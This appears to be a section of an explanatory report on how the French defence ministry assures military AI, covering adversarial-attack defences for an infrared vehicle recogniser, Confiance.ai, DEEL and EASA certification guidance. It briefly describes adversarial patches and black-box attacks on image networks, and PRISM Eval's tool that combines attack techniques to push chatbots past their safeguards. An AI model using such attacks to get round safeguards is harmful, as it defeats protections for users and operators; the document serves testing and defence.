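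PyRAT and PARTICUL won a prize from the ministry on 30 April 2025. The AID and the cyber defence command, COMCYBER, had asked companies and laboratories for ways to protect AI systems and detect attacks on them. More than ten took part. The jury also included experts from AMIAD and the DGA, according to Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

CEA-List proposed using its tools together against altered images. PyRAT would handle changes too small to see by proving that they cannot change the label. For visible changes, such as a patch stuck on a vehicle, CEA-List proposed PARTICUL, which learns which parts recur in a set of images, such as wheels or a turret, and gives each new image a confidence score based on whether it finds them. A low score could prompt an operator to check the image but would not prove that anyone had tampered with it.

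The other winner was PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up founded in 2024, according to ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*. Its tool, BET Eval, tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the ministry's own assistant. It combines basic attack techniques in many ways to see whether a model will produce dangerous content, reveal sensitive information or ignore its safeguards. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is secure, since a new attack may still succeed. PRISM Eval was also developing tools to block such attacks.

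The ministry's announcement includes no test results and doesn't mention a contract or any plan for the forces to use the tools. The prize also doesn't show that the AID paid to develop PyRAT or PARTICUL, since the CEA had presented both 17 months earlier.

### Do laboratory disturbances say anything about a battlefield?

Smoke, mud and camouflage nets change an image far more than a few brightness levels per pixel, and an enemy will not keep to the limits a researcher defines. It is therefore unclear how well a laboratory result applies in those conditions.

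The SAIDA papers offer a partial answer. With Tit and colleagues' method, a tester can use any model of disturbance that a computer can generate from ordinary random numbers, not just simple pixel noise. This might include heat haze or a failing sensor. The attacks have also become more realistic, since they now work after file compression and do not require access to the network's design.

The DGA also learns more from a laboratory test when a network fails than when it passes. If tiny changes are enough to make the infrared recogniser classify a truck as a tank, the DGA has good reason to reject it without a field trial. A pass is weaker evidence because someone has to choose the model of disturbance, and a failure rate of one in a million under the wrong model is a poor guide to the rate in combat. The paper asks researchers to state the limits of such methods and how far they depend on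 the data.

An attack in the field also has to work through a camera, from different distances and angles, on an object that may be moving. SAIDA did little work on this, though LinkMedia lists an internship on physical attacks against face recognition. PARTICUL is aimed at visible patches, but its confidence score is not a guarantee.

Both the proofs and the sampling method start from a particular image, so even with a good model of smoke, they would only show how the network behaves around the images tested. If the DGA tested 100 images of trucks, it would still need field trials to find out whether the trucks a drone encounters resemble those in the images.

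## How does this work relate to Confiance.ai and to civilian certification?

Proofs, sampling and field trials all produce evidence about the infrared recogniser, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. Confiance.ai, a large civilian programme, worked on that problem from 2021 to 2024. Several of its members make weapons, but there is no public evidence that the AID paid for the programme or was a member of it.

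### What Confiance.ai was and what it delivered

Confiance.ai began in January 2021 as part of a *Grand Défi* (grand challenge) on making AI secure, reliable and certifiable, as ActuIA reported. The State paid through the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, an investment fund, and its successor, France 2030. The budget was €45 million over four years, or about €11 million a year, which is close to what the AID spends on ASTRID projects across all fields.

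IRT SystemX, a technology research institute at Paris-Saclay, led Confiance.ai. The other founders were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, Valeo, the CEA, Inria and IRT Saint Exupéry, a similar institute in Toulouse. Airbus, Naval Group, Safran and Thales also make weapons or other military equipment. The programme eventually had nearly 50 partners.

In March 2024 the founders presented a complete engineering method and a catalogue of tools, many of them open source, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). The method follows an AI component from specification through design and evaluation to operation, as described in IRT SystemX's *Chapitre IA de confiance* (2025). Applied to the infrared recogniser, the four stages might look like this:

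1. **Specification:** engineers write down which vehicles the network must identify, in what conditions and with what error rate.
2. **Design:** they choose training images that match those conditions and a network small enough for the drone.
3. **Evaluation:** they measure its robustness, check whether people can understand its answers, and test whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.
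4. **Operation:** they watch for changes in the images or the error rate once the drone is in service.

The programme used assurance cases to connect all this evidence, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.ai project deploying AI in the service of critical systems*. An assurance case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that are easier to demonstrate, each of which needs its own test or proof. For example, "The recogniser is reliable in the stated conditions" could become three claims: the training images cover those conditions, sensor noise rarely changes the label, and the version on the drone's processor produces the same outputs as the original.

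An inspector can see at once which claim lacks evidence, but a missing claim is harder to notice. If the engineers forgot about decoys, the case could look complete and still leave out the most likely way for an enemy to fool the network.

### What happened after 2024

The Confiance.ai programme ended in September 2024. Its members decided to maintain the results, continue the research and promote industrial use across Europe, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*.

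The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit, has maintained the method and tools since 2025. Companies, laboratories and start-ups from Europe, Canada and Japan founded it. The association updates the open-source guidelines and tools with research partners, according to b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*, so the work has continued after State funding ended.

IRT SystemX also started a 48-month research project called CSIA (Trust in AI Systems). It covers generative AI and hybrid AI, which combines learned models with explicit rules or other knowledge. IRT SystemX plans about ten industrial test cases, according to its *Industrial and responsible AI*. The six industrial partners include Naval Group, Safran and Thales, and the three academic partners include ONERA.

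### What links Confiance.ai to defence?

Neither the AID nor the DGA was a founding member of Confiance.ai. When Krajecki and Serfaty listed the AID's AI partnerships in May 2021, four months after the programme's launch, they did not include it. The AID's report for 2021, published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, mentions that the agency took part in France 2030, but that plan covers many industries, so this does not show that the AID had a role in Confiance.ai.

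The founders of Confiance.ai said they were aiming at industry in general, and they included a car maker and a supplier of industrial gases. Some writers have nevertheless treated it as a military project, including al-Aukla (2024), whose master's thesis, *La sécurité à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle*, presented it as a French initiative to establish trust in defence AI.

The AID is linked to Confiance.ai through the programme's members. Inria and the CEA had agreements with the AID, and Thales employed Karim Tit while the AID helped pay for Tit's thesis on rare failures. Thales also uses the same engineering life cycle for aerospace and defence, and this life cycle draws on civil aviation guidance (Thales (2026)). A Thales engineer could therefore apply a Confiance.ai method to a radar even if the AID had not funded the method.

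Airbus could also use the Confiance.ai method in military work. In December 2025 the DGA awarded Airbus Defence and Space a contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to French military systems, in collaboration with AMIAD, according to ASDNews' *Airbus to Onboard Artifical Intelligence in French Armed Forces' Information Systems* (2025). The announcement does not show that Airbus has to use the method. The association's example test cases, autonomous systems and predictive maintenance, could be civil or military.

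### DEEL, the French-Canadian project

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) reportedly has a more direct link to the ministry, but there is little evidence for it. Teams in Toulouse and Quebec have worked since 2018 on machine learning that aircraft makers could certify. The first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. It produced more than 80 publications and eight software libraries, six of them open source, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL, le programme en intelligence artificielle robuste et explicable*. The researchers also wrote a white paper on machine learning in certified systems. A second phase has begun in France.

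ActuIA's profile of the DGA says the directorate is involved in DEEL, but gives no role, date or sum. The DGA might have paid, lent experts or only attended meetings. According to IID's *DEEL*, Thales, CAE, Bombardier, Bell and Canadian public funders funded the Quebec side, so any DGA money more likely went to the French side. That money might not have come from AID, since the DGA has other budgets.

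### The ministry's guide and civil aviation guidance

The ministry drew up its guide for people who specify or qualify military systems that contain AI. Its public description is a single slide by Krajecki and Serfaty. They called the guide an awareness document, meant to help people in defence AI think a project through, so it is not a binding standard.

Civil aviation guidance is far more detailed, but it is not finished either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026, and it still described both as proposals in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). A further proposal planned for 2026 is meant to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*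 (2025).

| Subject | Ministry's guide | EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Path to approval | A method from specification to qualification | Evidence from the first requirements to monitoring in service |
| Data | Problems linked to data | How engineers select, label and protect data, and whether the data represent real use |
| People | Acceptability of AI systems | Explanations, training, alerts, override and recovery |
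| Security | Computer security of AI systems | Cyber threats before and after entry into service |

The headings match well, but the slide does not give the requirements behind them, so the ministry's could be much looser or much stricter.

EUROCAE and SAE International, two industry bodies that set technical standards for aviation, are jointly writing a standard to go with EASA's guidance. The standard, ED-324, is a recommended practice for certifying products that contain machine learning. Its first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would therefore cover the infrared recogniser but not a drone that keeps learning during a mission.

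*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency white paper by experts from industry, research and defence ministries, divides the process of acceptance into two stages. Engineers first train and check the network on a development computer. They then install it on the equipment and check it again, because they may have had to remove connections or round off its weights to make it fit, and either change can alter some outputs. They also have to show that the processor always produces its output in time, which is difficult when several cores compete for the same memory.

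### One requirement, followed through both systems

An AI component's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it may operate. The recogniser's ODD might include vehicles up to two kilometres away, ground temperatures from −10 to 35 °C and light rain, but not smoke.

In civil aviation, the applicant states these limits early. EASA suggests that authorities then ask what the system should not do, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. Providing that evidence can take a lot of data. If engineers divide five conditions (distance, temperature, rain, time of day and viewing angle) into four bands each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent in every combination, they need 299 correct answers in a row for each, or about 306,000 images. They might reduce this number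 by showing that some combinations are equivalent.

On the military side, the closest public requirement comes from the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), the committee wanted every AI system to have clearly defined uses for which the ministry has tested, verified and approved it, or even certified it. It also wanted new checks when the system or its use changes. These points are close to EASA's approach.

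Civil regulators control flight paths and procedures, so the ODD of an airliner's system rarely changes, but in combat an enemy's reaction can change the ODD within a day. If the enemy starts covering trucks with sheets that hide their heat, camouflage becomes a sixth condition. With four types of sheet, the recogniser needs about 1.2 million test images instead of 306,000, and the enemy can still introduce a fifth type.

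The European Defence Agency's experts therefore expect military systems to depend more on checks during operation. A monitor could compare current conditions with the ODD and, when they no longer match, switch to a backup or reduce what the system may do. This works well for conditions a sensor can measure, such as temperature, but less well for camouflage nobody has seen before, because the monitor may not recognise it either.

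The drone also needs something safe to do when the monitor raises an alarm. A pilot can take over from an airliner's system, but nobody can take over from the drone if an enemy has jammed its radio link. The drone might then have to hold fire and fly home, and engineers would have to specify and test that response too.

### Why the ministry sets its own rules

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. It applies to civil aviation indirectly, because the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account in aviation rules. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response. A military recogniser could come under the Act if a company sold the same software for civilian border surveillance.

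Military AI is still subject to law despite the exclusion. The Defence Ethics Committee held that international humanitarian law, the French Constitution and national legislation apply to AI as they do to any other means of combat. A December 2024 circular from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces makes the DGA's technical authority responsible for deciding how much physical risk to people is acceptable from equipment the DGA buys. The DGA therefore sets the limit for its own purchases, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy an outside authority.

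The ministry has also declared defence AI an essential security interest, which allows it to use exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. The decision covers AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force. These systems still need qualification, but faster purchasing could leave less time for it.

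### Should the ministry rely on civilian methods?

Cost is a good reason to use civilian certification methods for military AI. The Ministère des Armées already planned in 2019 to rely on open civilian algorithms where it could, and the same reasoning applies to methods for checking them. Airbus, Safran and Thales already have to learn EASA's approach for their civil products, and a separate military process would make them do much of the work twice. Some equipment also serves both markets, and a military drone that shares airspace with airliners in peacetime must not endanger them.

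Defence and civilian bodies already cooperate on security. AMIAD worked with the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), Inria and the national metrology laboratory on general guidance about the risks of AI systems.

But civilian methods leave gaps. EASA's 2025 proposal is meant for systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. A drone that chooses when to fire after losing its radio link would fall into EASA's next category, advanced automation. Secrecy may also keep an outside inspector from checking whether the test images represent real use. The European Defence Agency's experts found that existing standards do not deal well with small data sets, frequent updates or the risk of a failed mission.

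The tolerable level of risk also differs between military and civilian systems. A mine-clearing robot that fails on one mission in 100 may still save lives, because the alternative is to send a soldier. No authority would accept that failure rate for an airliner's landing system.

Experts disagree about how early developers should plan for an attacker. The European Defence Agency's experts argued in 2025 that worrying about tanks painted pink is premature while vehicles still struggle to cross natural terrain without satellite positioning. They wanted developers to first get such basic abilities working through massive testing on open platforms. Teddy Furon, who led the SAIDA chair, thought defence engineers should assume an attacker from the start.

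Furon's position is stronger for the recogniser, since SAIDA's attacks needed only the network's outputs and an enemy has a clear reason to hide a truck. The other view makes more sense for a supply vehicle that cannot yet navigate a forest. The ministry could use the civilian process for both, but it would have to add tests in which people try to fool the recogniser, using data that civilian inspectors may never see.
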